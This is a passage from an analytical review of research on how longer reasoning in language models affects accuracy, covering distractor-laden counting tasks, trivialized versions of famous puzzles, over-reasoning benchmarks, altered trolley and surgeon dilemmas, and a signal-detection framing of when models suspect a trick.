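Budget forcing controls length more directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how a program can end the reasoning by inserting the marker that closes it, or prolong it by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait". Jang and colleagues used the first method to limit Qwen3's tokens. The model wouldn't have written the resulting trace on its own, though, and a sudden stop may leave a calculation unfinished.

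All these methods lengthen or shorten a single trace. Other ways of using test-time compute include sampling many answers and taking a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that treating all these uses of compute as one "budget" makes studies hard to compare.

### Counting two objects

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models released in the first half of 2025. Their main task was deliberately easy. Each question mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many objects there are, so the answer is always 2. In 2,500 questions the distractors are mathematical, such as statements of probability, and in another 2,500 they are pieces of Python code. The study also includes 200 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who sits where and owns what.

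With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, under both methods. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% when the researchers set budgets. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, on questions with five mathematical distractors. That drop didn't appear when the researchers set R1's budget.

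The table describes how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Task | Models | Set budgets | Five answers sorted by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Stayed high | Stayed high, with a small fall in o4-mini |
| | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | Noisy | Fell sharply |
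| Counting, code distractors | Claude models | Fell | Fell in Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| | OpenAI models | Rose | Little overall change |
| Logic grid puzzles | Claude models | Mostly rose | Fell |
| | OpenAI models | Rose in o3-mini, otherwise noisy | Fell |
| | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Noisy | Fell |

The Claude results on mathematical distractors are the best evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because they appear under both methods. The logic puzzles show that sorting answers by length can mislead. All nine models did worse in their longer answers, yet several improved when the researchers gave them larger budgets. This could happen if models write longer answers when they get stuck. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that a set budget may discourage unfocused exploration. Their data don't show which explanation is right, partly because the requested budget had only a modest effect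 on the actual length, so unchanged accuracy could mean that the reasoning hardly got longer.

On the code distractors, OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning but still scored below Claude Opus 4, even after Opus 4's score had dropped.

The study suggests that larger models may be more easily distracted, because R1 did worse than the two 32-billion-parameter open models. Three models from two companies are little evidence that size has an effect. The researchers also ran R1 compressed to 4-bit precision, but ran Qwen3 uncompressed.

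One published question shows how the error develops. In it, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them to you. A friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games, and highly likely that the number is divisible by 2. The task is to say how many games you have.

With a thinking budget of zero, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working and answered 2, so turning thinking off didn't remove all written reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it also found the correct reading and remarked that the problem was simpler than it was making it. It then returned to the percentages and suggested that their precision "might be hinting at something more complex". It considered 26, came back to two games, and then took the word "Calculate" as a sign that counting couldn't be enough. Its final answer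 was 13 × 2 = 26.

The model justified 26 by noting that it is even and no more than 38. But 19 positive integers, including 2, meet those conditions, so meeting them is no reason to choose 26. The 13 came from the probability that the games were imported, which has nothing to do with how many there are.

Read literally, owning a board game and a video game doesn't rule out owning others, and the phrase "at least 2 games" in the trace allows for this. But the total would then be unknown, so this reading doesn't support 26.

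Gema and colleagues found a similar drift when models predicted students' grades from their habits. For a student whose grade was 7.3, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning budget, 6.7 with 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In the longer traces, the model cited short sleep and nine hours of daily exercise as concerns, although study time was the best predictor in the data. Results across models were mixed. Including examples of other students with their grades removed the decline in accuracy in nearly every model, apparently because the models could look for a similar student.

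### Questions framed like famous paradoxes

The games question doesn't imitate any well-known puzzle. Gema and colleagues therefore wrote 812 more questions that do, and these are trivialized puzzles in the full sense. One is based on the birthday problem, which asks how many people a room must hold before two of them probably share a birthday. For 23 people, ignoring leap years, the probability is:

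1 − (365 × 364 × … × 343) ÷ 365²³ ≈ 50.7%

The well-known answer to the birthday problem is 23. The altered question states that a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and asks how many rooms there are. The correct answer is 1, because the question mentions one room, but a model reciting the well-known answer would give 23.

Under both methods, Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse on these questions as their reasoning got longer. Their answers often began with a remark that the problem resembled the birthday paradox or the Sleeping Beauty paradox, a puzzle about probability and memory loss. The resemblance was real, but the models then tried to apply the original's complex solution without checking whether the question still needed it.

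Adding more distractors lowered accuracy on the plain counting questions but, unexpectedly, tended to raise it on the paradox questions with set budgets. This happened in all the models, most clearly in o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra material makes the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the model focuses on the question itself.

This is good evidence that recognizing the puzzle causes some of the errors, because irrelevant text should otherwise make the questions harder. But it isn't conclusive. There were 92 questions without distractors and 180 at each of the other levels, so the mix of paradoxes may have differed. The raw reasoning of o3 was also unavailable, so nobody could use it to confirm that the model was applying a known solution.

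For o3, the familiar framing seems to matter more than the length. Its accuracy on the paradox questions stayed about the same from its shortest natural answers to its longest. It can evidently settle on the wrong kind of solution early, after which further reasoning neither corrects the error nor makes it worse. o3 also had the best score on the trivialized puzzles in Unpuzzles, so a model can do well on that set and still be misled by this framing.

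The study proposes that current training may reward models for recognizing known problems and algorithms instead of analyzing the question. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare a model before and after reasoning training, so it doesn't test this explanation.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks with longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, with set reasoning budgets. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose as the models reasoned for longer. If larger models and longer reasoning failed for the same reason, accuracy should have fallen.

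| Prize task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Memo trap | o4-mini and o3 improved; Sonnet 4 dropped when it began to use extended reasoning, then stayed level |
| Resisting Correction | All three improved |
| Redefine | Sonnet 4 improved; o3 and o4-mini were fairly stable |
| Modus Tollens | All three stayed above 98% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Sonnet 4 improved |
| Negation QA and Into the Unknown | Flat |
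| Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra | Little change, with most scores near perfect |

Longer reasoning therefore helped two of the three models on the memo trap, a task on which larger pretrained models had mostly done worse. The exception was Sonnet 4, whose accuracy dropped when it switched to extended reasoning, not as the reasoning got longer after that. The paper plots the memo trap accuracies as curves and gives no percentages.

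The researchers conclude that the failures caused by size differ from those caused by reasoning length. Their results show that a task can be hard for larger models without getting harder as reasoning gets longer. But near-perfect scores leave little room for a trend, and the models may have seen the Prize tasks in training. The researchers also compared pretrained models from 2023 or earlier with reasoning models from 2025. Running the counting, paradox and Prize questions on every size of one model family, at several reasoning budgets, would separate the two effects properly.

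Memory may matter for reasoning as well as for size. The memo trap and the birthday question both resemble something famous, which can mislead a model. One difference is that the memo trap states its unusual requirement outright, so a model can find it by rereading the prompt, while the birthday question doesn't indicate that the well-known calculation is unnecessary. This may explain why extra reasoning tends to help with the memo trap and hurt with the birthday question, though no one has tested this.

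### Unneeded reasoning in DNR Bench

Problems that aren't famous can also draw out long, useless reasoning. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that look as if they need working out but call for a short reply. DNR stands for "Don't Reason". Some prompts refer to documents that don't exist, some contain inconsistent arithmetic, and some can't be answered from the information given. Others are redundant or surround a simple question with irrelevant talk.

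In one prompt with contradictory numbers, a recipe uses 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, but the frosting uses 70 mL. An equal share of the remaining 80 mL would be only 40 mL. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 noticed the conflict early, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to justify an answer. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid such traps, the model answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

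The reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. The baseline is the length of GPT-4o's replies, not a measured minimum. With instructions on how to handle faulty questions, the ratio fell to between 2 and 20.

The main accuracy results count only answers that fit within 1,000 tokens. Weighting each category by its number of prompts gives these overall scores:

| Model | No instructions | With instructions |
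|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 40% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 49% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1% | 3% |

These scores treat answers that are too long the same as wrong ones. A reasoning model that needs 1,500 tokens to point out a fault gets no credit. When Bamgbose and colleagues gave instructions and removed the limit, both R1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4o on average. The 1% scores are evidence of long answers, but they don't show that these models can't recognize a faulty question.

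The choice of prompts also favoured GPT-4o. The researchers looked for seed prompts that triggered excessive or wrong reasoning in advanced models, partly by comparing their token counts with those of a non-reasoning baseline. They then used GPT-4o to write more prompts. GPT-4o mini graded the replies, and its verdicts matched the researchers' labels on human answers about 85% of the time. People averaged 82% on a sample of the prompts, which suggests some of the expected replies aren't obvious.

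Bamgbose and colleagues report that longer responses were less accurate, but they compared responses to different prompts. A confusing prompt can make an answer both long and wrong, so this is weaker evidence than sorting five answers to the same question. Their results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b provide a better check, because its reasoning effort can be set. Weighted in the same way, its scores are 39% at low effort, 37% at medium and 41% at high. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 30%, 30% and 28%. More effort barely changed either model's accuracy. DNR Bench is therefore strong evidence that reasoning models waste tokens on simple prompts, but weak evidence that the extra tokens make their answers worse.

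### Returning to the familiar solution, or following a distraction

Researchers have two main explanations for why longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. A longer trace gives a model more chances to leave a correct answer and return to a familiar solution. It may also lead the model to give irrelevant details more weight. Adding distractors made plain counting questions harder, as the second explanation predicts, but made the paradox questions easier, which only the first explains. Both explanations apply to the games trace, where the model abandoned a correct answer because the numbers looked important.

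Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested whether models abandon correct answers. They stopped each reasoning trace after every step, added a sentence that forced an immediate answer, and recorded where the correct answer first appeared. If the model's final answer was wrong despite an earlier correct one, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. Most of their models took images as well as text, but Qwen3 and another language model also showed harmful overthinking on text-only questions.

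Models often abandoned correct answers as they reasoned, at a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-answer questions. Among 4,842 traces where this happened, the usual causes were faulty logic and new interpretations of the image, and calculation errors were rare. Similarly, in the infertile rabbits example, a model replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

An answer that appears once may be a lucky guess, however. With four options, ten independent random guesses would include the correct one 94% of the time:

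1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower. This supports their argument, but the two kinds of question also differ in difficulty. Stopping at the first correct answer requires the answer key, so nobody can do it in practice. Ordinary early stopping shortened the reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

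Reasoning usually still helped overall. R1-VL, for example, scored 26.2% on a set of visual mathematics problems with no reasoning and 52.8% with its full traces, though it would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at the first correct answer. So a model can lose many correct answers while reasoning and still score higher than it would without reasoning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant lines of reasoning and there is a reliable way to choose between them, rather than because the reasoning is longer.

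The study used standard benchmark questions, so it shows that models abandon correct answers, but not that they switch to a famous puzzle's answer. Researchers could test for that switch directly by making a model answer the birthday question at points throughout its reasoning. If it answered 1 at first and 23 later, the longer reasoning would have led it back to the original puzzle.

Another follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), supports the distraction explanation. The researchers added irrelevant documents, unrelated chats or misleading text to questions from 11 existing datasets, so their material is less artificial than two-object counting. When prompts contained distractors, answers with longer reasoning traces tended to be less accurate, and wrong answers tended to come with more internal attention to the distracting text. Both findings are correlations, so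 an early mistake could still have caused both the long trace and the misplaced attention.

Models seem to be misled mainly by details that look usable in a solution, and irrelevance alone does much less harm. A later version of R1 scored 76.0% on the 2025 AIME without distractors, about 70% with irrelevant documents or chats, and 41.4% with text written to resemble the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell only from 93.0% to 90.0% under the same conditions. Gema and colleagues had found a similar contrast on their counting task, where remarks about philosophy or cognitive bias lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, far less than numbers and code did.

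Lee, Jo and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour through training. With misleading text in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across the datasets. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised this to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4. Most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers, though that reward may also have taught the model to ignore some of the distractions.

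## Altered moral dilemmas across models

People disagree about the original moral dilemmas, so a model's answer to an altered version counts as an error only if the change settles what to do.

### Changes that settle a dilemma

If the five people on the main track of a trolley problem are already dead, the main schools of ethics agree that pulling the lever is wrong. Utilitarians judge an action by its effect on overall well-being, and pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody. Deontologists judge it by duties and rights, which give no reason to kill that person either. A model that recommends pulling the lever has the facts wrong, whichever theory it applies.

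The principle behind a model's stock answer can give the right answer to the altered dilemma. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, GPT-5.5 justified pulling the lever in the standard dilemma by saying that one should minimize "overall loss of life". If the five people on the track are already dead, the same principle requires leaving the lever alone.

Researchers also often test models on an altered surgeon riddle, though it is about assumptions rather than a moral dilemma. In the original, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The usual solution is that the surgeon is his mother. If the altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, the question already gives the answer.

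Other changes shift the balance of a dilemma without settling it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a variant in which the five people are near death and the person on the other track is a young child. Suppose each of the five has a month to live and the child has 70 years. Pulling the lever would save five lives and end one, but it would save only five months of life and lose 70 years, so two utilitarians could disagree about whether to pull it. In another variant, the five tied themselves to the track on purpose, while the single person is there against their will. A model that recommends pulling the lever in either case may be repeating the usual answer to the original problem, or it may be giving a defensible answer to the altered one.

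Even when a change to a dilemma makes one answer clearly right, a correct answer may not show that the model took the change into account. In the version of the trolley problem where the five people are already dead, a model that always answers against pulling the lever will be correct without using that detail. This test works only for models that answer in favor of pulling the lever in the original.

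The same problem arises with the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Many models refuse to push him, so a version in which the five people are already dead would test very little, because refusing would still be correct. It would be better to replace the man with a shop mannequin. Pushing it would save five people and harm nobody, but a model reciting its usual answer would still refuse.

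### Recorded answers to altered prompts

One trolley problem in cpldcpu's collection has five dead people on the track. The prompt describes the whole scene and ends with "Do you pull the lever?" According to a note in the November 2024 version of the collection, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both non-reasoning models, solved it. The note doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models that failed. It probably predates o1, because the page lists later additions separately.

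*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* includes a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley rolls away from the five people. GPT-4o got full marks on this version with a prompt that made it list each phrase of the question and explain its meaning before answering. Its list noted that the trolley wasn't heading for the five people.

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) tried a surgeon prompt by Riley Goodside that starts with "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". The surgeon says he can't operate because the boy is his son, and the question is how this is possible. In both Anthropic's app and the API, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers.

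The boy could have two fathers, but nothing in the prompt requires it. Goodside's version leaves out the car accident and the injured father, so the second father in Claude's answer seems to come from the original riddle.

Anthropic had evidently seen this type of error before. Its system prompt for Claude 3.7, the standing instructions that the company adds to conversations in its app, included an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word in case the puzzle was a new variant. The company removed that instruction for Claude 4. Willison restored it in an informal trial, but Claude Sonnet 4 still needed several more prompts to get the riddle right. He doesn't mention whether thinking mode was on.

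*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that models also answer "the mother" when the question names the boy's mother as the parent who died. The paper compares this to the Moses illusion, in which many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. In both cases, the question quickly brings up a learned answer, and the paper warns against concluding from such errors that a model can't reason. That warning is fair for a single error, but measuring whether reasoning training makes the error rarer takes repeated trials.

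The best-known study of altered medical cases is *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, which Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. They gave several commercial models altered versions of lateral-thinking puzzles and ethics cases. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where part of the team works, they took the idea from Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower analysis.

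One case was based on a familiar dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. The team also altered the surgeon riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

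The transfusion error matters more in practice, because a doctor who followed the advice would prepare to overrule parents who had agreed to the treatment. But Mount Sinai's announcement gives no model names, error rates or numbers of attempts, and it doesn't compare reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones. That comparison would be directly relevant to Kahneman's distinction, because a long reasoning trace is the closest thing a language model has to slow analysis.

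| Date | Change to the original | Model | Attempts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Trolley moves away from the five | GPT-4o, after listing each phrase | One printed | Correct |
| November 2024 | The five are already dead | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | Not stated | Correct |
| November 2024 | The five are already dead | Other models tried | Not stated | Wrong |
| May 2025 | Surgeon is male and the boy's father | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | The boy has two fathers |
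| July 2025 | Surgeon is the boy's father | "Some" models | Not stated | The surgeon is his mother |
| July 2025 | Parents have consented to the transfusion | "Many" models | Not stated | Override their refusal |

There is much less evidence on altered moral dilemmas than on altered puzzles. Malek and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o on 97 altered puzzles. The records for dilemmas cover five prompts, mostly without a count of attempts, and none compares a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one on the same prompt. cpldcpu credits o1's chain of thought with better results on the whole collection, but most of that collection is puzzles and riddles.

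Medical cases would be a good place to start a proper comparison. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues tested 14 models, including o1-preview and a Llama model distilled from R1, on five medical versions of the trolley problem. All the models sometimes preferred the utilitarian choice to the deontological one. Because these were genuine dilemmas, they don't reveal recitation, but testing the same models on an altered version of each dilemma would reveal it.

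### Verdicts on the original dilemmas

When a model answers an altered dilemma by reciting its answer to the original, reasoning training can affect the result by changing that original answer. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl argued in 2025 that reasoning training does change it. They found that o1-mini gave utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas more often than GPT-4o, and called this a "utilitarian turn".

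Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with two ordinary models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two reasoning-trained ones (o3-mini and o3). OpenAI had already retired o1-mini. The original prompt opened with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer and the number of deaths. Across 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma, the reasoning-trained models again answered yes more often than GPT-4o.

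Himmelreich then tried three variations, each changing one feature of the prompt. The first reversed the order of "Yes or No". The second described the scenario in full instead of naming it. The third replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table shows the percentage of yes answers, based on 100 requests per cell.

| Dilemma | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
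| Trolley | Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| | Order reversed | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| | Scenario described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| | "Permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Footbridge | Original | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| | Order reversed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| | Scenario described | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
| | "Permissible" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

On the trolley problem, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained models almost disappears when the prompt describes the scenario or asks what is permissible. GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers to the original prompt, and the rest split about evenly between yes and no to the utilitarian choice. Himmelreich concludes that both types of model tend to favor the same answer on this dilemma and that reasoning makes the answer less sensitive to wording.

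He attributes GPT-4o's evasive answers to the phrase "Should I", which he thinks triggers safety training against giving advice. But the described version, which changes only how the prompt presents the scenario, also asks for advice, and GPT-4o answered yes all 100 times. The combination of naming the dilemma and asking for advice may have caused the evasions.

GPT-4o mini's answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. Himmelreich argues that they disprove the link between reasoning and utilitarian verdicts, because an ordinary model answered yes 100% of the time. But he notes that it also answered yes to the trolley problem when he swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not be judgments about pulling the lever. GPT-4o's answers to the described version support his argument better.

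The footbridge results partly support the original claim. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini recommended pushing the man 71% of the time and o3 43%, while neither ordinary model ever did. Yet the highest figure for the footbridge, 92%, belongs to an ordinary model, GPT-4o mini, when the question was whether pushing is permissible. (An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so the two questions aren't equivalent.)

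The reasoning-trained models also refused often. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, while o3 refused 55% of the time, answered "no" 40% and answered "yes" 5%. Reversing the order of the options cut the refusal rates to 52% for o3-mini and 28% for o3, mostly because both models answered "no" more often.

A test with altered dilemmas has to describe the scenario, because a prompt like "You know the Trolley Problem" refers the model to its memory of the original. Refusals should be scored separately, since they are neither recited answers nor correct ones. The test should also use several wordings of both the original and the altered dilemma, because a small change of wording moved GPT-4o from 14% to 100%.

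The baseline may not be stable even when the wording stays the same. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later. The difference is more than four standard errors, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the drop.

According to cpldcpu, GPT-4o solved the prompt with five dead people. That success would mean little if GPT-4o rarely pulled the lever in any trolley problem, but it always pulled the lever when Himmelreich described the standard scenario, and cpldcpu's prompt also describes the scenario. GPT-4o therefore probably did respond to the word "dead". This is an inference from two separate tests more than a year apart, and running both prompts together would be an easy way to confirm it.

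The greater decisiveness extends beyond OpenAI's models and two dilemmas. Across 14 models and 27 trolley scenarios, each framed by ten moral philosophies, the reasoning-trained models were more decisive than the others but didn't always agree better with the human consensus. A firm answer to the original dilemma makes recitation easier to detect because it provides a clear stock verdict for comparison, but it has no bearing on whether the model reads the altered version properly.

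### The reasons models give

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They wrote 640 short scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups, such as a doctor or a criminal. In half of the scenarios, the groups differed in size.

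Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted each answer's reasons into 16 types. Some are consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives. Others are deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Earlier reasons in the list count for more, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The score for an answer is essentially:

(consequentialist weight − deontological weight) ÷ total weight

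The score runs from −1 for entirely deontological reasons to +1 for entirely consequentialist ones. An answer that appeals first to the number of lives and then to equality scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used here to measure capability, gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because saving more lives can't be a reason when the groups are the same size. Still, the more capable models' reasons depended more on group size.

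That is mildly encouraging for altered dilemmas, where the model also has to choose its reasons based on the stated facts. But the facts in these scenarios don't contradict a famous version of the dilemma, so a model that adjusts its reasons for one girl and five elderly women can still fail to do so when the five people are dead.

Within model families, smaller models tended to give more consequentialist reasons than larger ones. GPT-4.1 nano gave more than GPT-4.1, and Gemma 3 4B gave more than Gemma 3 27B. Samway and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that small models get less safety training.

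They also varied whether models gave their reasons before or after the verdict. Reasons given before the verdict were mostly deontological, while those given afterwards were more consequentialist. A model's explanation after the fact is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its verdict, and a test of recitation shouldn't rely on asking models to explain their verdicts.

The judge's labels agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), but the check covered only two models. Samway and colleagues repeated a question up to ten times if a model refused or used the wrong format, so the scores leave out most of the refusals that Himmelreich found very informative.

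### Short cues and reasoning

An altered dilemma often differs from the original by one word or sentence, so it helps to know how much an unimportant sentence can shift a model's verdict. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five model families, with reasoning on and off. In the main task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The researchers added a cue favouring one group and, in a separate run, the same cue favouring the other. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by a group's name.

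On average, a cue moved the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on the main task, 17.7 on a test of social bias and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Asking the same question again without a cue moved the rate on the main task by only 1.1 points. On that task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the group that the cue favoured.

On the main task, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference or an emotional appeal, by 65% on average. It increased the effect of examples by 223%. The examples were three sample choices that each favored the smaller group.

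Blandfort and colleagues measure a cue's strength as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a group. Suppose a cue raises a choice from 50% to 60% without reasoning. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a shift in log-odds of 0.405. If reasoning changed the strength of that cue by the average amounts, the results would be:

- **Social pressure:** 0.405 × 0.35 = 0.142, which gives about 54%
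- **Examples:** 0.405 × 3.23 = 1.31, which gives about 79%

In their reasoning traces, models often rejected social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule, which may explain why the two differ. When the examples favoured rich people, DeepSeek's model inferred that the task gave priority to the rich.

A model that looks for a hidden rule may similarly treat an altered dilemma's resemblance to the trolley problem as evidence of what the question is about, and may give that resemblance more weight than the word "dead". Nobody has tested this, and the comparison used only low reasoning effort. A test of altered dilemmas could easily include a condition that adds an irrelevant sentence. If changing "five people" to "five dead people" moves the verdict by only about 15 points, the model is giving the change no more weight than it gives an irrelevant sentence.

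### Whether the model is repairing an odd question

A model that recites the standard answer to an altered dilemma may be answering the question the user most likely meant. People make mistakes when they write, and they rarely ask whether to save people who are already dead, so a model may read "five dead people" as "five people who will die." Similarly, someone who half remembers the surgeon riddle may include a detail that spoils it, and "the surgeon is his mother" would then be a helpful reply.

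This fits a bare prompt such as cpldcpu's better than it fits some of the others. "Emphatically male" is hard to explain as a slip, particularly when the same sentence identifies the surgeon as the boy's father. Claude accepts that the surgeon is a man and adds another father, so its reply doesn't restore the original riddle. The transfusion case includes a fact about the parents that a doctor would expect an adviser to use.

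A model that corrects a question it thinks is mistaken should also tell the user. If the question says the five people are dead, the model could reply that the lever should stay where it is, then add what it would recommend if the user had meant living people. That reply helps users whether or not they meant what they wrote. If the model answers only the corrected question without saying so, users who meant what they wrote can't tell that the verdict belongs to a different case.

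Yan and colleagues told models to read school problems literally, which removed only some of the errors, so charitable interpretation probably doesn't explain most of them. Nobody seems to have run the same check on moral dilemmas. The prompts in this table are invented, and each should distinguish between the two explanations.

| Change to the test | If the model repairs slips | If the model recites |
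|---|---|---|
| Add that the five died yesterday and that the wording is deliberate | Leaves the lever alone | Often still pulls it |
| Replace "five dead people" with "five bodies awaiting burial" | Makes far fewer errors, because a slip is less likely | Makes about as many errors, because the trolley and lever remain |
| Move the problem to a gas leak in a morgue | Treats the people in the morgue as alive | Answers correctly |
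| Offer "the question seems to contain a mistake" as a possible answer | Often chooses it | Rarely chooses it |

The morgue version is probably the most useful because it helps distinguish charity from recitation. A user could make a slip in any question, so a model that charitably corrects slips should also do so in an unfamiliar setting, whereas a model can recite an answer only when the question resembles a famous one. If a model treats the dead as alive only when there is a trolley, charity is a poor explanation.

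A model given the first prompt might treat "the wording is deliberate" as a typing error too, as one trace did with the Tower of Hanoi statement. It might still describe its answer as a repair, but it would be ignoring the user. Traces like that are long, so it would be worth running all four prompts with thinking mode on and off.

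## Suspecting a trick where there is none

A model can stop reciting the standard answers to famous questions either by reading the questions more carefully or by treating them as more likely to be altered. A model that treats every trolley problem as altered will correctly answer the version in which the five people are already dead, but it will misread the ordinary one. This overcorrection takes two forms.

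A model sometimes mistakes a classic puzzle for an altered version. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. To take an invented example, a model would overcorrect if it replied that switching gains nothing because the host opened a door at random, which is true in a known variant but not in the puzzle it was given.

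A model can also mistake a plain question for a riddle and invent a trick. For example, when asked how a cowboy could ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, it might answer that the town is on the International Date Line. If it answered that his horse is called Friday, it would instead be reciting the answer to the original riddle, in which he leaves on Friday.

o3-mini often declined to answer the footbridge dilemma. This is different from suspecting a trick, because a model can interpret a dilemma correctly and still not give a verdict.

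### Better reading or more suspicion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For famous problems, the signal is an alteration, and a test needs two rates:

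- **Hit rate (H):** the share of altered problems that the model treats as altered.
- **False-alarm rate (FA):** the share of genuine problems that the model treats as altered.

Two measures follow from them:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means the model treats altered and genuine problems alike, and higher values mean it distinguishes them better. The criterion is the position of the threshold, which is positive if the model is biased against calling problems altered and negative if it is biased towards doing so.

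In this table, a developer compares an old model with two possible replacements. All the models and rates are invented.

| Invented model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 21% | 1.65 | −0.02 |

If every miss is a recited answer, both replacements recite on 20% of altered problems instead of 50%, and they would score the same on a test made up only of altered problems. But the suspicious model improved only because it has a lower threshold for treating a problem as altered, and it is no better than the old model at telling altered problems from genuine ones.

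False suspicion causes more errors when more of the questions are genuine. Suppose users ask 1,000 famous problems, of which 100 are altered. The old model misreads 50 altered problems and 45 genuine ones, or 95 in all. The careful model misreads 29. The suspicious model misreads 20 altered problems and 189 genuine ones, or 209 in all, more than twice as many as the old model.

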